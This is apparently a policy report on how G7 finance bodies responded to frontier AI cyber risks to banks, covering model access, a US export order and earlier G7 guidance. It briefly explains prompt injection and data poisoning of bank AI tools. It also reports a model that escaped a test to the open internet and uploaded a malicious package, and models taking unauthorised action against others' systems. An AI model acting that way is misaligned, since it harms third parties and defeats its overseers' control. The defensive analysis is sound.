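| | Finance ministers, paragraph 21 (19 May) | Leaders' statement (17 June) |
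|---|---|---|
| What the group is to do | It "is undertaking additional efforts" | The leaders "ask" it to act |
| Mapping the cyber risks and opportunities of AI | Included | Left out |
| Information sharing and best practices | "Where appropriate" | "As appropriate" |
| Technology companies | No mention | Included in the finance ministers' discussions on AI |
| National cybersecurity agencies | No mention | The leaders encourage "further dialogue" with them |
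| Deadline or duty to publish | None | None |

The clearest advance is that heads of government have now asked the group to act. This gives its members a reason to put the work ahead of other tasks and makes it a little harder for the ministers to let the subject drop.

It is harder to tell why the leaders left out the mapping task. They did not cancel it, and the group did not need a new request to continue work it had already begun. The leaders may also have thought they had covered the task elsewhere. In the sentence before, they asked the finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks" from AI, which is almost the wording of paragraph 24. But that discussion is about AI in the whole economy, including productivity and jobs, and would not map how a frontier model could help someone attack a bank.

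In that same sentence, the leaders called for technology companies to join supervisors and financial institutions in the ministers' general discussions. They did not connect the companies to the Cyber Expert Group, where the companies' knowledge of the models would be most useful. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google attended a working lunch with the leaders at Evian. The lunch lasted about 110 minutes, and its title, as recorded in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), was mainly about adopting AI. The developers took on no obligations in the statement.

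Paragraph 21 did not mention national cybersecurity agencies, but the leaders did. This fills a gap, because the agencies handle software flaws and live attacks every day and finance ministries do not. The agencies already meet in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group. ANSSI reports that at the group's May plenary they welcomed new guidance on the software bill of materials for AI, a list of the components that make up an AI system. A bank with such a list can check more quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. The leaders wanted more dialogue between the agencies and "relevant institutions in existing G7 groups", so they evidently did not intend to create a new body. They did not specify how often the two sides should talk, or about what.

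Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the leaders' statement, including its passage on the Cyber Expert Group. In May, the finance ministers had consulted Kenya and South Korea, among others, on the Paris communiqué, which had no cyber passage, so these two are unlikely to have objected to the subject. Brazil and India are not listed as supporters of the leaders' statement.

Press reports also altered the leaders' request. iTnews wrote that the leaders would task finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts with assessing how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The leaders had left the broad discussion to the ministers and governors, and had not asked the cyber experts for an assessment. MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) reports a need for information sharing between regulators, banks and technology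 companies. In their statement, the leaders included the companies in the ministers' discussions and asked the expert group to share information, without specifying with whom.

### Whether Evian brought the decisions Katayama wanted

Katayama had hoped that the G7 would decide by Evian how to respond together to an attack, and had said that experts would spend the month before the summit developing concrete measures. The leaders' statement contains neither a decision on this nor any concrete measures, and it repeats two of the three tasks from May in almost the same words. The subject did reach the leaders, as she had wanted, but on the public evidence they had not decided on a joint response.

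The leaders or their officials may have settled something in private, but Katayama's later remarks make this less likely. On 24 June, a week after the summit, she raised the possible misuse of open-source AI products from China and said that such issues might come up at a later G7 meeting, held alongside the G20. She expected a common approach to "gradually take shape", according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. A minister would not normally speak this way if the G7 had just adopted a plan.

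In an interview a few days later, she said more specifically that banks might have to deal with many vulnerabilities at once and, since they could not fix all of them, "need to decide the order of priority". She gave measures against deposit outflows and money laundering as examples of critical areas. The G7 would discuss criteria for such choices, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026). No minister has given a clearer indication of what a "best practice" on frontier AI might contain, though the criteria were still up for discussion in July.

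In October, four months after Evian, the finance ministers jointly backed tabletop drills on frontier AI (Sellers, 2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*). Officials had not yet announced a date for the drills, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

### A weak text or a normal start

The May and June texts can be read as a sign that the G7 could not agree on much. Two months after the alarm over Mythos in Washington, the leaders had only asked for information to be shared "as appropriate". The ministers set dates for other subjects but not for this one. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, called the Paris talks in general "frank, sometimes difficult", in an AFP report that The Standard carried, though he did not list AI among the difficulties. Katayama had expected intensive work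 to follow, but the wording changed very little between May and June.

The other reading is that confidential expert work normally begins this way. The group has a permanent mandate and can start work without orders from ministers. Six weeks is also a short time to understand a new model, especially when several of the governments had no access to it. The governor of the Banque de France, François Villeroy de Galhau, put assessment before action in the French Treasury's press kit for the meeting, where he wrote that the challenge for the G7 was to develop "shared assessments" that would lead to decisions and tangible results. He was writing about the whole agenda, and progress on other items was no faster. On trade imbalances, one of France's main priorities, the ministers were also "light on plans for concrete measures", according to France 24's *G7 finance ministers call for action on trade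 imbalances* (2026). After Evian, the French think tank IDDRI judged that the G7 was still defining terms and looking for common ground on that subject.

Attackers could also use a detailed map of the risks, so the group may have done a good deal of work even though there is no public record of it.

The second reading accounts well for the lack of technical detail but less well for the lack of a deadline, since the ministers could have told the group to report to them in private by October without revealing anything to an attacker. Some useful advice can also be made public. On 22 May, three days after the communiqué, Japan's Financial Services Agency published a request to the institutions it supervises. It asked them, among other things, to treat frontier AI as a matter for senior management and to prepare for a large volume of patches. A single authority can act faster than a committee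 from seven countries and the EU, but the request shows that general advice was possible at that stage.

The work therefore probably started in the normal way, but the text was weak, mainly on accountability. The ministers and leaders promised no product by any date, so an outsider who sees nothing from the group cannot tell whether it is working in confidence, running late or doing very little.

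## Access to Mythos outside the United States

The G7 wanted its Cyber Expert Group to share more information about frontier AI, but when the ministers met in Paris, several of their governments had never used Mythos. An organisation without access cannot run the model on its own software to see what it finds, so it depends on published test results and whatever Anthropic or another government chooses to pass on.

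Lack of access to Mythos matters little for flaws in widely used software such as operating systems, because once one bank finds a flaw, the maker can issue a patch that protects everyone. But a flaw in software that a bank wrote for itself may stay hidden until someone runs a model on that bank's code. Supervisors who cannot test a model also struggle to judge whether its developer has exaggerated its abilities, or which banks' defences would fail against it. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a commentary from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that most decision-makers without access lacked the data, tools or networks to prepare for a crisis.

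### Who joined Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself. The project's eleven launch partners were all based in the United States. Nine were technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The other two were JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. The US government and its agencies also had access, according to Chatham House, as did the UK's AI Security Institute.

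Members could use Mythos only for defence, for example to search their own code and open-source software for flaws or to run penetration tests. Anthropic expected them to share information and best practices with one another "to the extent they're able", and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. The announcement did not require members to share information with outsiders.

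The programme became more international on 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. They had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the industries that Anthropic wanted to represent better, but does not include finance among them. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

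Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders cannot count the foreign banks among them. An unnamed source gave the Financial Times a list of countries, which Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces from TechCrunch. The list includes Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan but not the United Kingdom, though Anthropic had reportedly been preparing to offer Mythos to British banks since April.

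On 6 October Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into its Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access. All three levels include Mythos 5.1.

### Complaints from abroad and the Paris talks

In April, officials and bankers outside the United States worried that Anthropic would tell them less about Mythos than it told Americans. Several European officials were pressing their US counterparts to share what they knew, according to PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*, citing Bloomberg. The American head of one European bank had been promised a briefing. Champagne, the Canadian finance minister, wanted to raise the matter with other ministers because they had "a common interest" in keeping the financial system resilient.

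These complaints were more about information than access. A bank could learn from a briefing how dangerous the model was, but not what flaws its own software had. European governments soon wanted access to the model itself. The first group of users included no EU bodies, which led to fears, reported by Semafor, that the bloc would be left exposed.

At the Paris meeting in May, Katayama argued for "ensuring access to the frontier AI models among like-minded countries" so that they could reduce vulnerabilities together. She told reporters that the United States had given the other ministers a "very detailed explanation", but did not say what it covered. Afterwards, she said, no country "expressed a particularly negative view regarding access". This could mean that nobody opposed wider access or that nobody complained about the existing arrangements. It does not amount to an American promise.

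Japan was also seeking access through direct talks with Washington. Katayama said that Bessent had already visited Japan, and that the government and financial institutions had responded "very positively". In talks between the two finance ministries, Japan had indicated that it wanted a certain level of access, including through Project Glasswing. She thought many of the others in Paris expected their countries to do the same, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. She said the Five Eyes framework, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had also come up in the discussion. Japan and the three eurozone members of the G7 do not belong to it.

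In Jiji Press' *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"* (2026), Masaaki Taira, who led cybersecurity policy for Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party, predicted that developers would increasingly reserve their models for trusted partners, and said that Japan must "not be left out". He had met a senior Anthropic executive, who offered to help in any way the company could. But Taira thought the prime minister's office would have to work with the White House, because the risks now extended to diplomacy and security, which companies could not judge alone. Four weeks later, the US government overrode Anthropic's choice of users.

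### The export order of 12 June

The order reached Anthropic on the evening of Friday 12 June, three days before the Evian summit. It barred all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), an American official confirmed that the US Commerce Department had sent the letter.

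The letter did not explain the government's security concern in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round its safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

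For two weeks, American and foreign banks were both cut off from Mythos 5. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed Anthropic to release the model to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). More than 100 companies and federal agencies qualified, all based in the United States, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, so the American head start was short.

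The order probably did limited direct harm to foreign banks. It did not cover Anthropic's other models, so under its terms anyone still using the older Mythos Preview could have continued. But it did lasting damage to planning, because a bank cannot safely build its patching around a tool that may disappear within hours. A German Marshall Fund analysis similarly argues that defenders in general benefit from AI only if their access is reliable and uninterrupted.

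### The "trusted partners" scheme at Evian

The order gave the leaders at Evian an urgent reason to discuss access. Over the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries talked to the American delegation, mainly Lutnick, about letting "trusted partners" use advanced US models despite the restrictions. The Financial Times reported the idea first. Three diplomatic sources also described it to Reuters, whose report Arab News published as *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

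The proposal was still vague, and one source said the partners could be countries or companies. If a country qualified, its government might be able to pass access on to banks and supervisors. If only companies qualified, each bank would need its own approval, and a central bank or supervisor might get no access. The White House confirmed only that it had "an open line of communication" with allies and was working on its security concerns with Anthropic.

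Macron took up the idea on the last day of the summit. He led talks on it with the other leaders and technology executives and planned to push for European access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). According to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, he expected progress within weeks and argued that wider access was in Washington's own interest, since nobody would buy American AI that could be shut off at any moment. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, appealed to mutual interest at the same lunch: "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected."

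Progress came within weeks, but apparently not through the G7. The controls ended after talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. In July, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) still described the scheme only as a reported US-led initiative. By December, no G7 agreement on it had become public.

The US government now uses the name "trusted partner" for a narrower programme than diplomats at Evian had wanted, which was a way for allies to get round American restrictions. The US programme is part of how the government decides which companies can use the most advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that membership is highly sought after but the rules are unclear.

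### American control after the order

After the controls were lifted, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported. Fable 5 became available to the general public again, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved Glasswing organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government, according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

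In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the newest models. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* (Constantin, 2026), the government had to approve the lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. A White House official denied that the government approves companies' AI releases, according to the CNBC report, which ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The denial is hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved.

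The administration finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August but reportedly did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether it ruled out sharing models with foreign governments. Finance ministries outside the United States therefore could not tell whether Anthropic was free to give them its next model.

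The EU's experience suggests how long access could take. At the end of May, Anthropic told the European Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on secure terms, a source told Agence Europe, and the export order arrived before ENISA had started. In September, three months after the offer, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Techzine reported that Anthropic had a newer version by then, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. ENISA does not supervise banks, and its access would help European banks only if it passed on what it found.

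### Whether wider access makes banks safer

Much of the case for wider access comes from Anthropic itself. In June it expected rivals to catch up within 6 to 12 months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the best cyber tools to cope. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations describes US policy as an attempt to create a "window of opportunity", in which defenders get new capabilities before attackers do. Attackers may get those capabilities before a bank outside the programme has found its own flaws. The links between banks strengthen the case, because an attack on a foreign bank without access could delay payments to an American bank that had it.

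In his interview, Taira said that some earlier models could also find vulnerabilities, so Japan could begin work without Mythos. Banks that have not yet fixed the flaws those models can find would gain less from a better one, and access to Mythos does not by itself speed up testing and patching. Still, this is a better argument for starting early than for doing without the strongest model, especially if attackers will soon have one as capable.

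The main argument against wider access is that every new user is another possible source of leaks or misuse. A dishonest employee, or a criminal with a member's stolen login, could use the model for attacks. Safeguards against misuse are hard to build because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. The model can also cause harm without a malicious user. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic disclosed in September that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a badly configured test and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library.

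These risks justify careful vetting, but they are a weak reason to select users by nationality. A well-run bank in Frankfurt or Tokyo can protect a login as well as a New York bank can. Nationality matters more if the worry is that a foreign government might use the model for its own attacks, but the June letter did not say whether that was the concern.

Other governments worried about depending on American companies even when they had access to Mythos. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that the June order left some of them doubting that they could rely on US AI. An analysis at Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that the order had intensified ambitions for "AI sovereignty" in many countries. Building an alternative would take years, however, and banks need to patch their systems now. In practice, governments were using American AI while also working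 on alternatives. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would work with the American ecosystem where they could and "build around what we can't".

### Chatham House's case for cooperation

On 3 June, Chatham House published its commentary on what "middle powers", countries other than the United States and China, can do when they are unlikely to build the next Mythos themselves. One option is to align with a superpower, offering an American or Chinese company public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for its best models. Chatham House accepts that this may bring real benefits, but warns that an aligned country could still lack the best models in a crisis. The export order issued nine days later illustrated this risk, because it made no exception for allies.

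Chatham House prefers middle powers to coordinate with one another. They could build on an existing network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include the EU, the UK, Kenya and Japan, by adding cross-border teams to respond to attacks. They could also negotiate with AI companies as a bloc. A large group of buyers would have some leverage, because the companies need their customers' trust and would not benefit from a disruption of the whole system. Switzerland, Singapore or the UK could host confidential channels for emergencies.

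The plan's weak point is that the companies no longer decide alone. Even if a bloc of customers persuaded Anthropic to widen access, the Commerce Department could still refuse. Sharing information is more promising, because one member with access can warn the others about flaws in software they all use. The Cyber Expert Group could do the same for finance, and it has an advantage over a club of middle powers because the US Treasury co-chairs it. But the Treasury did not issue the June order, and nothing in the group's mandate lets it overrule the department that did.

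## The group's September 2025 statement on AI and cybersecurity

The "past work" that the ministers mentioned in Paris most likely means a five-page statement from September 2025, seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos. The G7 finance ministers and governors were already expecting it in May 2025, when they said at Banff, Canada, that they looked forward to the Cyber Expert Group's "assessment of the risks and opportunities that AI presents for cybersecurity". The mapping task they recorded a year later in Paris covers almost exactly the same topics, so the group was in effect returning to a question it had already answered.

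ABA Banking Journal's *G7 group issues document on AI benefits, risks to financial system* (2025) summarised the group's statement for American bankers on 25 September. HM Treasury published the statement in the UK on 6 October, according to *G7 statement on AI and Cybersecurity*, a client note from the law firm BCLP.

### Defence, attack and attacks on AI itself

The G7 Cyber Expert Group divided the effects of AI into three categories: AI can strengthen a bank's defences, make familiar attacks worse, or become a target itself.

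The defensive uses include anomaly detection, in which software learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything unusual, such as a clerk's account copying customer files at three in the morning. Fraud detection applies the same idea to payments, for example by stopping a large transfer to a new payee minutes after a password change. The group also wanted banks to use AI to spot deepfakes, the synthetic images or voices that criminals use to try to pass identity checks. AI could summarise incidents for the staff who monitor a bank's network, and check suppliers for signs of trouble. It could also "detect software vulnerabilities, and prioritize vulnerability patching".

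AI helps attackers write more convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. A criminal with a chatbot can write thousands of them, each mentioning the recipient's branch and a recent purchase. Criminals can also clone a chief executive's voice and phone the accounts department to order a transfer. AI may also produce malware (harmful software) that keeps changing so that a bank's security tools do not recognise it. The group's remaining example was "automated exploit development".

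When AI itself is the target, the attacker may try one of the following:

- **Data poisoning** means tampering with the data from which a model learns. A gang could pass small fraudulent payments through accounts that look honest until the bank's fraud model treats the pattern as normal.
- **Data leaks** happen when confidential information escapes through an AI tool. An employee might paste a client's loan file into a public chatbot.
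- **Prompt injection** means slipping instructions into text that a model will read. A complaint sent to a bank could contain a line telling its AI assistant to reveal another customer's details.

Prompt injection works because large language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* explains that security teams therefore have to treat even support tickets and system logs as untrusted. An AI tool that summarises incidents reads this material, so a bank that installs one, as the group suggests, gives attackers a new way in while speeding up its own defence.

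### Seven questions for banks

The group's advice to financial institutions consists of seven questions that they "may consider". *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July bulletin from Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, covers many of the same topics but suggests actions instead.

| Subject | The group's question (2025) | A related suggestion from OSFI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Do the bank's governance frameworks respond to new AI risks? | Set clear triggers for escalating problems, and limits on what AI may do alone |
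| Secure design | Does the bank design its AI systems to be secure from the start? | Check AI-written code for vulnerabilities before using it |
| Data | Does the bank vet its data sources and track where data came from? | Allow only approved sources, and keep sensitive data out of public AI tools |
| Monitoring | Does the bank log and review anomalies and unusual cases? | Log and review what AI agents do and which tools they use |
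| Identity | Can its systems withstand impersonation and AI-enabled fraud? | Give each AI agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible |
| Incident response | Do its plans cover AI-enhanced attacks and incidents specific to AI? | Write and test response plans for AI incidents |
| Expertise | How will the bank get enough skill to evaluate and monitor AI? | Improve senior managers' understanding of AI |

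Only the questions on identity and incident response mention criminals who use AI. The rest are mainly about AI that the bank runs, and none covers how quickly the bank can install a patch. A bank that used no AI could skip most of the list, but a model like Mythos would still threaten it, because the flaws such a model finds are in ordinary software.

The group's suggestions for financial authorities are just as general. Authorities might improve their understanding of AI, encourage boards to take an interest, add AI to existing risk management, and talk to technology firms, academics and the industry about what AI can do. Elsewhere, the group included AI developers among those with whom authorities should "collaborate closely". This is stronger than paragraph 21 of the Paris communiqué, which gives developers no role.

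### Dependence on one AI provider

The group also worried that many financial institutions might rely on the same AI provider and that the provider might suffer a serious cyber incident. It thought the damage would depend on what the institutions used the service for and how easily they could replace it. Customers can phone the bank if a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours fails, but if twenty banks use one provider's model to screen payments for fraud, an outage would force all of them to choose between letting payments through unchecked and delaying them.

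The group described this danger but did not suggest what to do about it. Supervisors have since given some specific advice. According to QA Financial's *Europe’s AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk*, Germany's BaFin issued guidance in December 2025 that highlighted the need to assess how hard it would be to leave a provider, keep models and training data portable, and negotiate meaningful audit rights. OSFI suggested that banks find out which critical operations depend on AI, rehearse an outage with manual fallbacks, and report heavy dependence on one provider to the board.

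In June 2026 Anthropic's two newest models did become unavailable, because of the US export order rather than a cyber incident. The group had not considered political causes, but its point about substitutes still applied, since users with a workable alternative had less to lose.

Banks can also share a weakness without using AI, if many of them run the same flawed software. The group did not discuss this risk in its passage on concentration, although the risk is closer to what worried finance officials about Mythos.

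### The statement after Mythos

The group predicted AI's use in defence more accurately than its use in attacks. The heading "Automated Exploit Development" matched Mythos's main advance, which was writing exploits, but the text under it didn't describe AI doing this. It described AI that searches networks and software libraries to speed up attackers' reconnaissance, the search for a way in. On defence, Mozilla used Mythos to find flaws in Firefox much as the group had imagined, and by July 2026 OSFI was suggesting that banks use frontier models to rank risks and speed up patching.

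In the statement, the group mentioned the growing autonomy of AI systems as a source of new risks, but in its examples of attacks a human is in charge and AI helps. It did not discuss models that find and exploit flaws largely on their own. A year later, Martin reported that tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had led to models taking unauthorised action against other organisations' systems.

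The group also did not foresee how many flaws such models would find. Its statement mentions setting patching priorities, which implies that a bank cannot fix everything at once, but it does not suggest that maintainers would ask for reports to come more slowly, as some did in 2026. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since warned that organisations that cannot keep up with a faster patching cycle face greater operational risks.

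The group considered inequality between banks only as a matter of skill, writing that institutions without AI expertise "may be disproportionately vulnerable". A bank can hire or train experts, but in 2026 even a bank with excellent experts could lack Mythos because Anthropic or the US government had not approved the bank's access.

Two practical omissions matter more, because the group could have dealt with them without predicting anything about Mythos. First, the group encouraged governments to monitor AI but did not suggest what should prompt them to do more, such as a model passing a particular hacking test. Each authority had to decide when monitoring was no longer enough.

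The statement also lacks a channel for urgent findings. The group recommended "public-private dialogue", which suits a discussion of trends but not an urgent warning about an unpatched flaw. Some countries have standing arrangements. In April 2026 British authorities, financial firms and the National Cyber Security Centre discussed the new models in their Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The Cyber Expert Group's members contact one another during real incidents, so they may have private arrangements for sharing urgent findings. But they did not mention any in the statement, and a bank reading it would not learn whom to call.

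The group expected the implications of AI to "continue to evolve", so it had good reason to set a date for reviewing the statement, but it did not. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). It would be unfair, though, to blame the group for failing to predict the abilities of a model that Anthropic had not yet announced.

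### What mapping, sharing and best practices add

The 2025 statement already maps the risks roughly, but it gives them all much the same weight. The group did not estimate which attacks were most likely, which would do the most damage, or which parts of the financial system they would hit. A new map would add to the statement if it included these estimates, for example by identifying software whose failure would stop payments at many banks. In its press kit for the Paris meeting, the French Treasury gave the work a narrower focus than the ministers did. The French presidency wanted to build on earlier G7 work by studying how "the most recent models capable of identifying multiple vulnerabilities" affect cybersecurity, a subject the 2025 statement covered in only a few words.

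The main change on information sharing is who is supposed to act. In 2025 the group mostly encouraged others to talk to each other, and itself promised only to keep "advancing dialogue across G7 jurisdictions". In the Paris communiqué, the G7 ministers described the group as working to improve information sharing. This could produce the missing channel for urgent findings, or it could only lead to a few more presentations at the group's regular meetings.

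Adding best practices would improve the statement most, because it consists mostly of questions. A bank can answer "yes" when asked whether its incident plans are up to date without knowing what a good plan contains. It would learn that from a best practice, perhaps a description of how another bank rehearsed installing fifty urgent patches in a week and decided which systems to fix first.

American banks already use a more exact format, an industry checklist called the CRI Profile. It condenses more than 2,500 regulatory expectations into statements that a bank confirms or cannot confirm, according to American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*. One such statement is that the board or a similar body has approved the bank's strategy for managing technology and cyber risk. The bank can then report the same result to several regulators. If the group wrote its best practices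 this way, supervisors in different countries could compare banks more easily, though the communiqué does not commit it to doing so.

None of the three tasks would give a bank access to a model it cannot otherwise obtain. The tasks also do not require the group to agree on a threshold for action, although the group could include one in its best practices.

### The case for a cautious text

The group's stated aim in 2025 was "to raise awareness", not to set guidance. MLex's *G7 warns finance ministers, central banks of AI cyber risks, opportunities* (2025) likewise described the group as "stopping short of issuing guidance", and BCLP told its clients that the text offered "timely insights" but no new expectations.

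This restraint makes good legal sense because the group's members work under different laws. A fixed patching deadline in a G7 text might contradict one country's rules or have no legal basis in another. Of the eleven reference works the group listed at the end of the statement, only the EU's AI Act is a law. Questions avoid these legal problems because supervisors in Tokyo and Rome can ask a bank the same question and each judge the answer by their own rules.

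An authority with its own powers can be much firmer than the G7 group. In May 2026, New York's financial regulator issued an advisory on frontier AI that referred banks and insurers to its existing, binding cybersecurity regulation. Security Boulevard's *NYDFS to Financial Sector AI Is No Longer Just an Innovation Risk* (2026) interprets the advisory to mean that faster attackers change what counts as reasonable security under that regulation. The regulator could raise its expectations without a new rule because it already had a binding one, which the G7 group does not.

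But the legal argument does not fully explain why the statement is so vague. The group's January 2026 statement on encryption that quantum computers could not break (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2026) carries the same disclaimer about guidance, but it contains a roadmap for a coordinated move to the new encryption. Planning was probably easier there because the remedy was already known. The group had less to recommend on AI in 2025. By July 2026, OSFI's bulletin showed that an authority could suggest specific measures against AI risks and still let banks decide which to adopt.

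## The group's guidance on preventing and recovering from cyberattacks

The group had been publishing advice on cyberattacks for nine years before its September 2025 statement on AI. Most of it is in the Fundamental Elements, a series of short, non-binding guides that began in 2016. The group wrote nearly all of them before Mythos, but much of the advice should still apply, because an attacker with a frontier model gets into a bank through the same kinds of flaws as any other attacker. A 2026 note in an IMF series draws attention to how quickly and widely AI can find vulnerabilities, and argues that new types of attack are not the main concern for financial stability. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) says that existing frameworks remain relevant, but that AI may change the speed and scale of attacks enough to require different assumptions.

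### Basic security and how to check it

The G7 (2016) opened the series with *G7 Fundamental Elements of Cybersecurity for the Financial Sector*, which sets out eight elements: a cybersecurity strategy, governance, risk assessment, monitoring, response, recovery, information sharing and continuous learning. In practice, a bank's board decides how much cyber risk to accept. The bank then ranks its activities by importance, works out the risk to each, and adds protections until the remaining risk is within the board's limit.

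The ranking is the most useful part now, because a bank can use it to decide which patches to install first when it cannot install them all. The G7 also wanted authorities to map the critical functions of their financial systems, such as payments and settlement, and find single points of failure. The group could base the AI risk map that the ministers announced in Paris on these older maps.

The G7 asked firms to review their strategies regularly and "when events warrant", so a bank following the 2016 text had reason to revisit its plans in April 2026 without waiting for new guidance. But the text calls for "timely" responses without specifying how fast they must be, so a bank that takes six weeks to install an urgent patch could still believe it complies.

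A year later, the G7 published *G-7 Fundamental Elements for Effective Assessment of Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a guide for those who check a bank's security. It lists five signs of a mature institution, one of which is an understanding that "disruption will occur". A bank that relies too much on keeping attackers out may neglect its plans for resuming work after a breach. Those plans matter more when an AI model can find a flaw before anyone has written a patch for it.

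The G7 also advised assessors to favor tests of what a bank can do over reviews of its policies. A supervisor could apply this to patching by measuring how long a bank takes to install an urgent update on a test system. The guide does not include this test.

### Imitating a real attacker

Threat-led penetration tests copy the methods of real attackers and target a bank's staff and procedures as well as its systems. *G-7 Fundamental Elements for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2018) describes three teams. A red team attacks, and a blue team, the bank's ordinary defenders, must respond without knowing that a test is under way. A white team supervises and can stop the test if it endangers real services.

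Before the red team's attack, an intelligence company reports on who might target the bank and how, and the team uses that report to plan. Afterwards, the bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses. Its supervisor agrees to the plan and follows up on it. Authorities can also share the most common weaknesses without naming the banks.

These tests could show whether a frontier model can get past the staff and monitoring of a well-defended company, which the AI Security Institute had to leave open in April, but only if the red team uses such a model. The weak point is the intelligence report, because testers who have no specific information about threats to a bank may choose which attackers to imitate by their past activity in the sector or region. A model released last month has no past activity, so a bank could pass a test that accurately imitates last year's criminals but leaves out attacks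 that use the new model. The intelligence company can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by supplying new information during the test.

### Suppliers and their software

The G7 (2018) announced the testing guide in October 2018, along with a guide on third-party providers. The US Treasury says the group later revised the third-party guide because financial institutions were using outside providers for more of their central functions. The new version covers the whole technology supply chain, which can mean any purchase of IT services, software or hardware, according to the Bundesbank.

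In its revised guide, the G7 (2022) asks each institution to keep an inventory of its suppliers that records what each one does, which systems it can access and what data it holds. Institutions might also ask software suppliers for a bill of materials that includes open-source components. Contracts can give the institution rights to audit and test a supplier, and should require the supplier to report events that could weaken its security. Institutions also need a plan for moving a supplier's service elsewhere. Authorities should combine information from many institutions to find the suppliers they all depend on.

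The inventory and the bill of materials have become more valuable because a bank without them has to ask its suppliers one by one whether a newly found flaw affects it. According to a G7 statement (2026), Germany and Italy negotiated the Cybersecurity Working Group's guidance on such lists for AI systems, published in May.

The guide is less useful for open-source software, because it relies on contracts and the volunteers who maintain open-source code usually have none with the bank. It is also not entirely clear whether suppliers should tell banks about flaws that nobody has exploited yet. The G7 expects suppliers to share information that could affect their clients, but its examples are serious incidents, the end of support for a product and new critical subcontractors. A bank that wants to hear about unexploited flaws should write that into its contracts.

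### Ransomware and clean backups

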